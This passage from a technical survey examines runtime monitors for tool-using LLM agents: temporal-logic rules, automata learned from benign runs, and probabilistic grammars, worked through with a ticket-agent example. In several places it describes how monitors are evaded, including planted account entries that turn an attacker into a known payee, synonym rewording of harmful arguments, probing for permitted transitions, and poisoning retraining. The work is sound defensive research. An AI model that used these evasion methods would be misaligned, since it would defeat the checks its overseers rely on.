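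Blocking can also do damage. Elkoussy and Perez point out that stopping partway through a transaction can leave a system in an inconsistent state. If the monitor stops the ticket agent after it changes a customer's billing address but before it changes the delivery address, the update is left half-finished. Undoing the first change or calling a person may be safer than halting. The risk with advice is that a mistaken rule can lead the agent to take a wrong action it had not planned. If someone wrongly translated the ticket procedure as requiring a write in every ticket, a monitor like MENTOR would advise the agent to change a record even when the customer had only asked a question.

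### Recorded attacks replayed through MonPoly

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much a set of written rules could detect in existing recordings of attacks. They fed the recordings to MonPoly, a monitor for first-order temporal logic with time limits, without running any agent. Each of their five general rules requires approval before one kind of risky action: deleting something, disabling a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a device or setting.

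The AgentDojo recordings analysed in most detail come from GPT-4o, released in 2024. At least one rule fired in 1,354 of the 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%). The second benchmark, STAC, has 483 chains of calls that look harmless individually but lead to a harmful one. The rules flagged the harmful last call in 347 of these chains (71.8%). Two monitoring engines other than MonPoly, one with a machine-checked proof of correctness, flagged the same number, so a bug in MonPoly is unlikely to explain the result. MonPoly processed at least 52,000 events per second, so speed wasn't a problem.

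The rules also fired on 36 of AgentDojo's 123 ordinary runs, or 29.3% (95% interval 22% to 38%). The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on how common attacks are. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack and the rest were ordinary, only about 2% of flagged runs would contain an attack. Kekatos and colleagues accept that the alarms are no basis for blocking calls, and suggest using the rules to select runs for human review.

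The averages combine rates that vary widely by kind of task. In banking, the rules fired on 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of ordinary runs, because both involve moving money. In travel, the figures were 16.5% and 11.1%.

A rule fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, a rule fired only at that call. Some of the early firings are probably coincidences, since the same rules often fire on the legitimate part of a task. On STAC, a rule fired early in only 11.8% of chains.

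The main reason for the poor precision is that the traces almost never contain approvals. A rule that requires approval before a payment then fires on every payment, and a list of risky tool names would give the same result. Kekatos and colleagues counted what the recordings contain, including those of R-Judge, a third collection of labelled agent runs:

| Share of runs that record it | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
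|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| User confirmation | 4.6% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Identity of the object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after the action | none | none | none |

Better logging alone would not supply the approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and never speaks again, so they cannot approve a proposed payment. The τ-bench policy requires the agent to ask before changing anything, and in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs the user gives permission before the change. But τ-bench has no labelled attacks, so it can't be used to measure detection. Because timestamps were missing, Kekatos and colleagues could test rules with time limits, such as consent within the past 24 hours, only on logs they wrote themselves.

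Rules that use the available data did better. One flags a transfer only if the payee has not appeared earlier as a sender or recipient in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it reduced alarms on ordinary banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. There were only 25 ordinary runs, so the improvement is five runs. Across all the models' recordings, the rule removed 75 false alarms from 700 ordinary banking runs. It could not have added any, because it flags only transfers that the earlier rule also flagged.

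An attacker can exploit a rule that relies on earlier data. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in the text the agent reads, formatted like an account entry with the attacker's payee number. In 94% of the banking attacks that the rule had flagged, the monitor now treated the attacker as a known payee. They fixed this by accepting a payee only if it appears in the response to a lookup the agent itself made. None of the planted lines then worked, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The monitor still accepts whatever the lookup returns, so an attacker who first sent the victim a small payment would presumably appear in the genuine transaction history as a known sender.

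### Errors in translating a policy

A monitor enforces the formula it is given, which may differ from the policy people intended. The retail policy in τ-bench, for example, allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Kamath and colleagues translate this into a condition that the payment method matches the original or that its identifier contains the text "gift_card". They call the translation faithful, but the condition does not check that the card exists or belongs to the customer. A refund to a stranger's gift card would go through unless another rule or the refund tool blocked it.

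The paper's example login rule has the opposite fault. The policy lets customers identify themselves by email, or by name and postcode, but the printed formula accepts only an email lookup. A monitor using that rule alone would block order lookups for customers properly identified by name and postcode.

Rules written by a language model can miss hazards more often than they raise false alarms. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write AgentSpec rules for household robots. About 96% of the actions those rules flagged were hazardous, but the rules missed 29% of the hazards. Sapien's generated policies sometimes failed because they contained wrong assumptions about the data, such as requiring the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury".

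MENTOR tests its translation before using it. One language model writes the formulas, and another writes sample traces from the manual and labels them as compliant or not. Software compares the labels with the formulas' verdicts, and the models revise whichever is wrong. Anand and colleagues say that agreement is evidence of a correct translation, not proof. They used Claude Opus 5 throughout this process, so the comparison would miss any misreading of the manual that both roles shared. Weaker models produced formulas that led to lower compliance.

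A correct formula can also fail if the definitions it relies on are wrong. Kekatos and colleagues initially recognised approvals by searching tool names for certain strings, including "ack", short for "acknowledge". "Slack" also contains those letters, so 595 calls to tools such as invite_user_to_slack counted as approvals. Each one stopped the rules from raising alarms for the rest of its run. Correcting this and a similar error about read-only tools raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%.

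## Learning the permitted sequences from recorded runs

If nobody has written the rules down, a program can build an automaton from logs of acceptable runs and use it as the specification. At runtime, the monitor simply raises an alarm when the automaton has no transition for the next symbol. Deciding which sequences to accept beyond those in the logs is harder.

### From system calls to tool calls

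Learning permitted sequences from recorded runs comes from intrusion detection. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest et al., 1996) showed that short sequences of system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, can characterise the program's normal behaviour. Unfamiliar sequences may therefore indicate an intrusion. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents' tool calls.

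In 2001, Wagner and Dean instead derived their models from a program's source code. When several parts of a program call the same function, each call must return to the part that made it. A finite automaton that doesn't track the caller accepts impossible runs, which enter the function from one place and return to another. Wagner and Dean's stack model tracked the callers and excluded such runs, but it was far slower. Tickets nest just as function calls do, so monitoring the ticket agent involves the same choice between an exact model and a fast one.

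Source code is less useful for agents because a language model chooses each tool call during the run. Recorded runs are usually the only material available.

### What recorded runs leave undecided

If the ticket agent's logs contain tickets nested one, two and three deep, they are consistent both with a procedure that allows any depth and with one that caps nesting at three.

Gold proved in 1967 that more examples of permitted runs do not solve this problem in general. In his setting, a learner receives permitted runs one at a time and guesses a language after each. Every permitted run appears eventually. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the right language and never changes its guess afterward.

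Suppose a learner succeeds on every procedure that caps nesting depth. We can give it runs nested one deep until it outputs a cap of one, then add runs nested two deep until it outputs a cap of two, and so on. These runs eventually include every permitted run of the procedure without a cap, but the learner keeps changing its answer, so it fails on that procedure. No learner can therefore succeed on all the capped procedures and the uncapped one. Examples labelled as forbidden would help, but logs of acceptable runs don't contain any.

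The agent's usual behaviour may also differ from what the rules permit, a problem Gold's theorem doesn't cover. Someone who knows the rules has to remove forbidden habits, such as the repeated write in *o r w w*, from the training data. Conversely, a permitted procedure for a rare emergency may never appear in the logs.

### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Many learning algorithms start from a *prefix tree*, which has one state for each distinct prefix in the logs. The tree accepts only the recorded runs and their prefixes, so it would reject most new runs of an agent whose runs vary widely. For example, Cho and colleagues found 1,730 different sequences among 2,000 runs of the bug-fixing agent SWE-agent.

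To generalise, the learner merges states, which means treating different prefixes as the same situation. Methods differ mainly in which states they merge. Cho and colleagues compared several on SWE-agent:

| Method | States it merges | Number of states | Steps of new runs it can replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPNI | Those that no forbidden example keeps apart | 59,510 | 64.6% |
| EDSM | Those with the most evidence for a merge | 1 | 100% |
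| k-Tails (k = 2) | Those with the same continuations, up to two symbols | 333 | 97.1% |
| Alergia | Those with similar next-symbol frequencies | 35 | 99.9% |
| Last-activity | Those that the same symbol leads into | 25 | 99.9% |

EDSM's perfect score is uninformative because its one-state automaton accepts every sequence. The RPNI result is odd, because standard RPNI allows any merge that no forbidden example contradicts, so without forbidden examples it should also end up with one state. Instead, Cho and colleagues' implementation left the tree almost unmerged and ran into its 120-second limit on most datasets. Their headline compression figures, of up to 3,036 times fewer states than RPNI, are therefore relative to something close to the raw logs.

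The last-activity automaton is Cho and colleagues' own method. Suppose the ticket agent's log contains the run *o r o r c c* twice and nothing else. The prefix tree is a single line of seven states. The method merges the two states that follow an open into one state, O, the two that follow a read into R, and the two that follow a close into C. It keeps the start state separate and adds up how often the log contains each transition:

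| From | To | Count |
|---|---|---|
| start | O | 2 |
| O | R | 4 |
| R | O | 2 |
| R | C | 2 |
| C | C | 2 |

Finally, a filter deletes any transition that occurred only once, unless it is the only one leaving its state. Here it deletes nothing. If the log had contained the run only once, the two transitions out of R would each have occurred only once. The filter would have deleted at least one of them, and the automaton could not have replayed the run it was trained on.

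The number of states is always the size of the alphabet plus one, so Cho and colleagues' alphabets of 6 to 42 symbols produce automata with 7 to 43 states. They nevertheless present these state counts as evidence that agents' behaviour is compact. They also call the automaton "provably minimal" in the abstract on the ICML conference website, but explain in the full paper that it is not the minimal automaton for the recorded prefixes.

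Merging states this aggressively loses the nesting. The automaton can go from R to C and then from C to C, so it accepts *o r c c*, in which the agent closes two tickets after opening one, and the same run with any number of further closes. It has no marked end states, so it also accepts every prefix of an accepted run and cannot detect that a run ended with a ticket open. However, it rejects the permitted run *o r r c*, because no read followed another read in the log.

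This automaton works well for rules about adjacent actions. From enough clean runs, it can learn that a write comes only directly after a read. But if other actions may come between a backup and a deletion, it cannot learn that the backup must come first. For example, after training on several runs of *backup, read, delete* and several that only read, it accepts *read, delete*, which destroys records that have no backup.

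Cho and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful run can pass if every pair of adjacent actions in it appears in the logs. Their automaton rejected every random sequence they tried and at least 99.9% of shuffled runs, but these tests are easy because a long shuffled run almost always contains a pair that never occurred in training.

### How many runs are enough

Cho and colleagues also derive how many runs the learner needs in order to observe every transition. A transition that appears in a run with probability p is missing from all of N independent runs with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−Np). If there are r transitions, each with a probability of at least p, the chance of missing any of them is at most r·e^(−Np). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to have

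N ≥ (1/p) ln(r/δ).

The ticket procedure permits 14 transitions, counting the first open. If each appears in at least 1% of runs and we accept a 5% chance of missing any of them, we need 100 × ln(280), or about 564 runs. If the rarest appears in only one run in 10,000, we need about 56,000 runs.

For SWE-agent, the bound is about 693 runs. But it covers only transitions above the chosen minimum probability, and Cho and colleagues kept finding rare commands until they had processed about 1,200 runs. The bound also guarantees only one observation of each transition, whereas the filter usually requires two. It assumes that all runs come from the same distribution, which a new model, tool or kind of customer request can change.

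### A monitor that looks for loops

Cho and colleagues trained their automaton on both successful and failed runs, so whether it accepts a run predicts success no better than chance. Their online monitor instead examines how the run moves through the automaton, using the number of different states visited and the *cycle rate*, which measures how much the run loops through the same states. It also raises an alarm if the agent stays in one state for five steps.

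The results below come from replaying recorded runs. The last column compares the share of flags that were correct with the share expected from flagging runs at random.

| Dataset | Failed runs flagged | Flags that were correct | Relative to random flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | 85.9% | 1.02 |
| τ²-bench airline | 79.2% | 76.0% | 1.27 |
| τ²-bench retail | 60.0% | 31.0% | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | 100% | 16.0% | 1.00 |

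Cho and colleagues summarise the SWE-agent result as an F1 of 0.904, where F1 is the harmonic mean of the first two percentages. They note that a program that flagged every run would score higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

The figures also imply that the monitor flagged about 84% of the successful SWE-agent runs, so stopping every flagged run would have discarded most of the agent's successes too. The monitor flagged runs on average 32% of the way through, and Cho and colleagues count the remaining 68% as computation saved.

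Only the airline result is clearly better than random flagging, and even there the monitor flagged more than a third of the successful runs. It appears to have flagged nearly every run on SWE-smith.

A stricter setting is more useful. With only the cycle-rate rule and a threshold of 0.957, the monitor raised no false alarms on SWE-agent and caught 11.3% of the failures. The test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 5%. Such a monitor could stop some failing runs with little overhead, but this test also measured task failure rather than violations.

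### A longer memory and limits on arguments

Dang's monitor, Praetor, tracks more of the run. Each of its states consists of a tool's name and up to three names before it. After training on enough copies of *o r o r c c*, it would reject *o r c c*, because in training another open always followed the first read.

Even with the longer window, the automaton can't count. After training on three nested tickets, *o r o r o r c c c*, it would accept *o r o r c c c*, in which the agent closes three tickets after opening two. The last four symbols are *o r o r* after both the second and third reads, so the automaton is in the same state at both points.

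Praetor discards states with fewer than three recorded outgoing transitions. Taken literally, this rule would discard the final state of every run in a procedure without loops, then the state before it, and so on back to the start. Presumably the software counts the end of a run as a transition.

Each remaining transition also has limits on the call's arguments:

- For numbers, Praetor widens the recorded range by 5% of the value at each end. If past refunds ranged from $20 to $100, it accepts $19 to $105.
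- For arguments with a fixed set of values, it accepts only those in the logs.
- For free text, a small model converts each recorded string into 384 numbers that represent its meaning. Praetor averages them and accepts a new string if it is about as close to the average as the recorded strings were.

If the tool or an argument fails its check, Praetor blocks the call, returns an error and stays in the same state so the agent can try something else.

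Dang tested Praetor on Agent Security Bench, a collection of attacks on agents, and compared it mainly with Aegis, a firewall that scans each call separately and also tracks how often events occur. On three structured workflows (customer service, operating-system automation and database administration), attacks succeeded 79.0% of the time with no defence, 12.8% with Aegis, 2.2% with Praetor and 0.8% with both. Praetor took a median of 2.2 milliseconds per call, mostly to convert text, compared with 8.2 for Aegis.

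Praetor did worse on open-ended work, where attacks succeeded 8.6% of the time against a travel planner and 12.6% against a research agent. Ordinary runs of these agents vary more, so the learned automaton permits a wider range of sequences.

None of 3,000 multi-step attempts to steal data succeeded in the structured workflows. A simple list of known tools, with no knowledge of sequences, would have stopped the attempts that relied on a tool absent from the training runs. These made up 42% of attempts for the customer-service agent, 28% for database administration and 15% for operating-system automation.

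A bigger concern is that Dang took the ordinary runs from a different benchmark, ToolBench, so Praetor may have rejected some attacks because the two benchmarks differ in style. In a real deployment, attacks would not differ from ordinary runs in this way.

The experiments with different window lengths give better evidence that memory matters. Dang built 200 attacks in which a harmful call follows three ordinary ones. All of them succeeded when states included one earlier tool name, 45% succeeded with two, and none with three. Attacks that begin with more ordinary calls might require a longer window, but the share of ordinary tasks that failed because of a blocked call rose from 2.0% with three names to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

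The 2.0% figure is two failures in 100 runs, with a 95% interval of 0.2% to 7.0%. Praetor blocked 12 calls across those runs, which suggests agents often recovered from a mistaken block. About two thirds of the blocked calls were part of rare tool sequences, and the others had arguments slightly outside the learned limits.

### Checking where arguments come from

An attacker can get around the limits on free text by changing the wording. When Dang replaced words in harmful arguments with synonyms, 18% of 500 variants passed. Dang therefore requires sensitive arguments, such as file paths and database queries, to match the logs exactly. This reduces the evasion rate to 0.4%, provided somebody has listed every sensitive argument.

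The argument checks matter because an attacker can discover the permitted sequences. In another experiment, Dang let an attacker submit 100 calls and see which ones Praetor allowed. The attacker recovered 88% of the permitted transitions, including transitions to all the high-value tools, but succeeded with a harmful argument in 1.2% of attempts.

Exact matching works for a fixed set of file paths but not for the email addresses a ticket agent writes to, because a new customer's address is not in the logs. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) also blocks actions that are inconsistent with known legitimate runs, but it records where each argument's value came from: the user's prompt, a trusted data source or an untrusted one. If the address in past runs always came from the user's request, such a monitor could accept a new customer's address from a request and reject one the agent copied from an untrusted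 web page.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on order with a check on meaning. In one example, a hospital agent analyses a patient's symptoms and then refers the patient to one or more departments. The recorded runs include referrals to orthopaedics and psychiatry in both orders. TraceAegis infers that the two referrals are on the same level and splits each run into units, such as "analyse the symptoms, then refer to orthopaedics". This should let it accept new combinations of familiar units, whereas the last-activity automaton would reject any pair of departments it had not observed in that order.

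If the order passes, TraceAegis checks whether the steps make sense together. Sending a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department fails this check, even if the same tools often occur in that order. The automata above could not detect this mismatch from tool names alone.

TraceAegis assigns each tool only one level. The agent opens outer and inner tickets with the same tool, so both get the same level and cannot be told apart by it.

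TraceAegis achieved F1 scores of 0.93 in healthcare and 0.96 in corporate procurement on a benchmark with 1,300 ordinary and 300 abnormal runs per scenario. Liu and colleagues built the benchmark themselves, and its abnormal runs either break the order of steps or fail to make sense, the two faults TraceAegis is designed to detect. TraceAegis also identified attacks by a technology company's internal red team, which attacks the company's own systems to test them.

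### New behaviour and retraining

A monitor that learns from past runs will block legitimate behaviour that is new. Dang measured this by replacing 20% of an agent's tools. With the old automaton, 24.0% of ordinary tasks failed. After people reviewed and approved 350 new sequences and Praetor added them to its model, the failure rate fell to 3.8%. Dang estimates the review work at 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. That is enough time to recognise a routine change but perhaps not a carefully disguised attack.

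Training on more recorded runs makes ordinary tasks fail less often when the agent stays the same. In Dang's results, increasing the number of runs from 500 to 5,000 lowered the failure rate on ordinary tasks from 2.0% to 0.2%. The success rate of attacks on the structured workflows rose slightly, from 2.2% to 2.6%.

Replacing the language model can also cause false alarms, even if the tools stay the same. Cho and colleagues trained automata on one model's runs and tested them on another's. The automata could replay an average of 96.2% of the behaviour in airline customer service, 97.2% in retail and 99.0% in telecoms. The airline runs average about 25 steps, so if the 3.8% of unfamiliar steps were spread evenly, about 62% of runs would contain at least one and trigger a strict monitor. Unfamiliar steps probably cluster in fewer runs than that, but an operator would still want to collect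 new runs before switching models. Cho and colleagues also trained an automaton on all four models' runs, and it could replay each model's behaviour perfectly.

Retraining can also let an attacker influence the model. If Praetor learned automatically from live traffic, an attacker could repeat a suspicious sequence until it counted as normal. Dang therefore recommends collecting the initial runs in an isolated environment with carefully chosen prompts, and adding later behaviour only after a person approves it. These isolated runs are safer but may not resemble real customers' requests, so the monitor is likely to raise more false alarms when it goes live.

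Liu and colleagues designed TraceAegis so that new runs can add relations between tools but never remove any. If a bad run gets into the training data, adding good runs will not correct the model, so the operator would have to remove the bad run and rebuild the model.

Even a correct approval can permit too much. Suppose the ticket agent's first write times out, Praetor blocks the second, and a reviewer reasonably approves the retry. Because Praetor's transitions depend on tool names and arguments but not on results, the updated automaton would also permit a second write when the first had succeeded.

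## Scoring a partial run with a probabilistic grammar

A learned automaton either allows a transition or rejects it, so it returns the same verdict for an action seen in half of all runs as for one seen in one run in a thousand. The automata learned from ticket runs also fail to count nested tickets correctly. A *probabilistic context-free grammar* (PCFG) addresses both problems. Its rewriting rules can describe nesting of any depth, and each rule has a probability, so the grammar assigns a probability to every complete trace. A monitor can then calculate the probability of the run so far and of each possible next action.

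### The ticket procedure as a grammar

The ticket grammar uses the four actions and three *nonterminals*, which are symbols that the rules replace: S for a whole ticket, B for its contents, and T for one item in those contents. The probabilities here are invented.

| Rule | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| S → o B c | 1 | A ticket is an open, some contents and a close |
| B → T B | 0.7 | The contents continue with another item |
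| B → nothing | 0.3 | The contents end here |
| T → r w | 0.5 | The item is a read followed by a write |
| T → r | 0.3 | The item is a read alone |
| T → S | 0.2 | The item is another ticket |

To generate a run, we start with S and keep replacing nonterminals, choosing each rule with the probability shown. The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of the rules that produce it. For *o r w c*, the rules are S → o B c, B → T B, T → r w and B → nothing, so the probability is 1 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. If a grammar can produce the same trace in several ways, we add the products, but the ticket grammar produces each trace in only one way.

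The rules also enforce the procedure. Only T → r w produces a write, so every write directly follows a read. Every open has its own close, and nothing can follow the close of the outermost ticket.

### The probability of a prefix

The *prefix probability* of u, written P(u), is the total probability of all complete traces that begin with u. Infinitely many traces begin with *o r*, but we don't have to list them. After the open, the contents must include at least one item (0.7), and that item must begin with a read (0.5 + 0.3). Whatever happens afterwards still counts, so

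P(o r) = 0.7 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.56.

Both rules for an item that begins with a read contribute to P(o r), because a write may or may not follow. If a write follows, only T → r w remains possible, and P(o r w) = 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. If the agent then closes the ticket, P(o r w c) = 0.105, which is the probability of the only complete trace that begins this way. No rule allows two writes in a row, so P(o r w w) = 0.

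The probability that the next action is a, given the prefix u, is the ratio P(ua) / P(u). Speech recognition needed this ratio long before anyone monitored agents. Jelinek and Lafferty (1991), in *Computation of the Probability of Initial Substring Generation by Stochastic Context-Free Grammars*, wanted to predict the next word a person would say from the words so far. After *o r*, the ticket grammar gives:

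| Next action | P of the longer prefix | Probability after o r | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.3500 | 0.6250 | 0.68 |
| r | 0.1176 | 0.2100 | 2.25 |
| c | 0.0630 | 0.1125 | 3.15 |
| o | 0.0294 | 0.0525 | 4.25 |

For example, the close requires the item to be a read alone (0.3) and the contents to end there (0.3), which gives 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.063. Dividing by 0.56 gives 0.1125.

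The run could also end after u. The probability of this is the probability of u as a complete trace, divided by P(u). It is 0 after *o r* and 1 after *o r w c*. The monitor can therefore detect that an agent stopped with a ticket open, which Cho and colleagues' last-activity automaton could not do.

### Surprisal, and the difference between rare and forbidden

The last column of the table shows the *surprisal* of each action, which is minus the base-2 logarithm of its probability given the actions before it. Halving the probability adds one bit. The surprisals of the actions in a prefix add up to minus the base-2 logarithm of the prefix probability. For *o r w*, they are 0, 0.84 and 0.68 bits, and the total is −log₂ 0.35, or 1.51 bits (the rounded values add up to 1.52).

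Surprisal is infinite for a forbidden action and finite for a permitted one, however rare. The ticket agent has a probability of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 of opening another ticket directly after an open. The prefix *o o o o* therefore has a probability of 0.14³, or about 0.0027, and a total surprisal of 8.5 bits. Nine opens in a row have a probability of about 1.5 in ten million but are still permitted. Checking whether the prefix probability is zero gives an exact test of viability for the full ticket procedure, which no LTLf formula can express.

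The prefix probability by itself is a poor measure of how unusual a run is, because it falls as the run gets longer. A routine ticket with 20 reads, each followed by a write, has a prefix probability of 0.35²⁰, which is less than one in a billion and far lower than that of the nine opens. A fixed threshold on the prefix probability would eventually flag every long run. The surprisal per action is more informative. It is about 0.75 bits for the routine ticket and 2.84 bits for each further open.

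It is better still to compare each surprisal with the average at that point in the run. After an open, the next action has an average surprisal of 1.39 bits, so another open, at 2.84 bits, is about twice the average. Deciding which differences should raise an alarm is a separate problem.

The 0.0027 for *o o o o* is the probability that an ordinary run begins with four opens. Neither it nor the other numbers give the probability that the agent is misbehaving. Whether four opens are evidence of misbehaviour also depends on how often a misbehaving agent would produce them. If misbehaving agents never nest tickets, four opens are evidence that the agent is behaving normally.

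### Adding up infinitely many continuations

The calculation of P(o r) assumed that the probabilities of everything that could follow add up to 1. This can be false even when the rule probabilities for each nonterminal add up to 1. If tickets produce new tickets faster than they close, some runs never end, and the probabilities of the complete traces add up to less than 1.

The *total weight* of a nonterminal is the total probability of all the finite strings it can produce. Let x be the total weight of S. The actions o and c each have weight 1, so B has the same total weight as S. An item is either a read, with or without a write (0.8), or another ticket (0.2x). The contents either end (0.3) or continue with an item and more contents, which gives

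x = 0.3 + 0.7 × (0.8 + 0.2x) × x.

The solutions are 1 and about 2.14. The total weight is always the smallest non-negative solution, here 1. For larger grammars, a program can find it by starting from 0 and repeatedly substituting the result into the right-hand side. In this example, that gives 0.30, 0.48, 0.60, 0.69 and so on, approaching 1.

Now suppose that an item is another ticket with probability 0.6, a read and a write with probability 0.3, and a read alone with probability 0.1. The smallest solution is then 5/7, so a run ends with probability 5/7 and goes on opening tickets forever with probability 2/7. Runs can go on forever because a ticket contains 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 items on average, and therefore 2.33 × 0.6 = 1.4 inner tickets. With the original probabilities, a ticket contains only 0.47 inner tickets on average and runs end with probability 1, which makes the grammar *tight*.

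A further difficulty is *left recursion*, in which a nonterminal's replacement begins with the same nonterminal. If we had written the contents rule as B → B T instead of B → T B, it would describe the same runs with the same probabilities, but a parser reading from the left would have to allow for every possible number of items before reading the first one. A program that tries these possibilities one at a time would never finish.

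The sum has a closed form, however. The probability that the contents have at least one item is

0.3 × (0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + …) = 0.3 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.7) = 0.7,

the same as before. If several nonterminals can begin with one another, a matrix P replaces the 0.7. Its entry for X and Y is the probability that X's replacement begins with Y. The sum I + P + P² + … equals (I − P)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A program needs to calculate this inverse only once for each grammar.

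### Parsing methods from 1991 to 2023

Jelinek and Lafferty built their method on CKY, a parsing algorithm that fills in a table of *inside probabilities*. Each entry is the probability that a given nonterminal produces exactly a given stretch of the input. CKY requires every rule, except a special one for the empty string, to produce either two nonterminals or a single symbol. In this form, the ticket grammar's six rules become 16.

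To find the probability that a nonterminal X produces a string beginning with a given stretch of input, the method considers every way to split the stretch in two. A nonterminal Y must produce exactly the left part, and the nonterminal after it, Z, must produce a string that begins with the right part. For each split and each pair Y Z, the method multiplies the weight with which X leads to Y Z at its left edge, the inside probability of Y for the left part, and the prefix probability of Z for the right part. It then adds up the products.

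In the rewritten ticket grammar, the rule S → O D has probability 0.7. O produces the open, and D produces non-empty contents followed by the close. The sequence *o r* can only be split between *o* and *r*. O always produces *o*, and D's output begins with *r* with probability 0.8, so the result is again 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

The running time of this method grows as N³n³ + n⁴, where N is the length of the prefix and n is the number of nonterminals. In *A Fast Algorithm for Computing Prefix Probabilities* (2023), Nowak and Cotterell reduce this to N²n³ + N³n² by changing the order of the sums. The original method goes through X, Y and Z again for every combination of start, split and end points. But the terms that involve Y depend only on the start and the split, so the new method adds them up once and stores the result. For 100 actions and 20 nonterminals, the formulas imply about 17 times less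 work, ignoring constant factors.

The speed-up is for *dense* grammars, in which almost every combination of three nonterminals forms a rule. Written procedures rarely have dense grammars. With eight nonterminals, the rewritten ticket grammar could have 512 rules with two nonterminals on the right, but it has only ten. The new order does little to speed up a program that skips the missing rules.

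Stolcke (1993), in *An Efficient Probabilistic Context-Free Parsing Algorithm that Computes Prefix Probabilities*, uses a different parser, Earley's, which suits a monitor better. It reads the input from left to right and keeps a list of rules that could be in progress, with a dot showing how far each has got. It also accepts rules of any length, including empty ones such as B → nothing. Stolcke attaches a *forward probability* to each entry, which is the total probability of all the ways to produce the prefix and arrive at that entry. After the ticket agent's first open, these entries are waiting for an action:

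| Rule in progress | Waiting for | Forward probability |
|---|---|---|
| T → • r w | r | 0.35 |
| T → • r | r | 0.21 |
| S → • o B c (an inner ticket) | o | 0.14 |
| S → o B • c (an empty ticket) | c | 0.30 |

If the agent reads, the parser moves the dot in the two entries where a read comes next. Their forward probabilities add up to 0.56, the new prefix probability. The entry T → r • w, where a write comes next, has forward probability 0.35. The other entry is complete, so the parser returns to the ticket's contents and adds entries for what could follow. If the agent writes and then writes again, no entry allows the second write, so the prefix is impossible.

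The computation needed for each new action depends on the grammar. In the worst case, it grows with the square of the prefix length. If the grammar limits how many parses a stretch of input can have, the computation grows in proportion to the length. It can be constant for grammars that a parser can process without trying alternatives, although Stolcke notes that this generally requires Earley's original *lookahead*, which checks upcoming symbols before choosing a rule. A monitor does not have those symbols when it scores an action.

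The form of the rules also affects how much work the parser does. With B → T B, the contents of a ticket could end after any item, so after each item the parser has to complete one B for every item so far. With the left-recursive rule B → B T, it has to complete only one, so the work per action stays constant even without lookahead. Since the matrix inverse computes the infinite sum, the left-recursive rule is better for long tickets.

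### Turning the grammar into a grammar of prefixes

*Prefix Parsing is Just Parsing* (Pasti, Opedal and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert any PCFG into a second grammar that produces the prefixes of the original's strings, each weighted by its prefix probability. Any ordinary parser can then score a prefix by treating it as a complete string of the new grammar. Unweighted prefix grammars were already a textbook exercise, and the paper adds the weights.

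The construction keeps all the original rules and adds a primed copy of each nonterminal, which produces a non-empty beginning of whatever the original produces. In any rule, the prefix must end inside exactly one of the symbols on the right. The symbols before that one are complete. The symbols after it disappear, and the new rule's weight includes their total weights. For a rule X → α₁ … α_K with probability p, the construction adds one rule for each position k from 1 to K:

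X′ → α₁ … α_{k−1} α′_k, with weight p × τ(α_{k+1}) × … × τ(α_K),

where τ is the total weight and the prime has no effect on an action. The new grammar also has its own start symbol, which becomes either S′, with weight 1, or nothing, with weight τ(S). In the ticket grammar every total weight is 1, so each new rule keeps the probability of the rule it came from:

| Original rule | New rules |
|---|---|
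| S → o B c (1) | S′ → o (1); S′ → o B′ (1); S′ → o B c (1) |
| B → T B (0.7) | B′ → T′ (0.7); B′ → T B′ (0.7) |
| B → nothing (0.3) | none |
| T → r w (0.5) | T′ → r (0.5); T′ → r w (0.5) |
| T → r (0.3) | T′ → r (0.3) |
| T → S (0.2) | T′ → S′ (0.2) |
| new start symbol | Start → S′ (1); Start → nothing (1) |

The two rules T′ → r combine into one with weight 0.8. The result is no longer a probabilistic grammar in the usual sense, because the weights for S′ add up to 3. They don't need to add up to 1, since the prefixes of one run are not mutually exclusive.

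The new grammar produces *o r* in only one way once the duplicate rules are combined. Start becomes S′, S′ becomes o B′, B′ becomes T′, and T′ becomes r. The weight is 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. For *o r w*, the last step uses T′ → r w instead, which gives 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

If no rule has more than two symbols on the right, the prefix grammar's size is at most 8/3 times the original's, plus 3. Pasti and colleagues measure size by counting one for each rule and one for each symbol on its right-hand side. In the ticket grammar, S → o B c has three symbols, so we first split it into S → o D and D → B c, which makes the grammar's size 17. The bound for the prefix grammar is then 48, and its actual size is 42. Splitting longer rules can triple a grammar's size, so the overall increase can be more than a factor of 8/3.

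The construction also works with just two weights, "possible" and "impossible". Any context-free parser can then check viability exactly, with no probabilities to estimate.

To get the probabilities of all possible next actions, a program could score every one-symbol extension of the prefix separately. Pasti and colleagues avoid this by adding one position where any action can occur, each with its own variable θ as a weight. For the ticket agent after *o r*, the total weight of all the extensions is

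Z = 0.35 θ_w + 0.1176 θ_r + 0.063 θ_c + 0.0294 θ_o.

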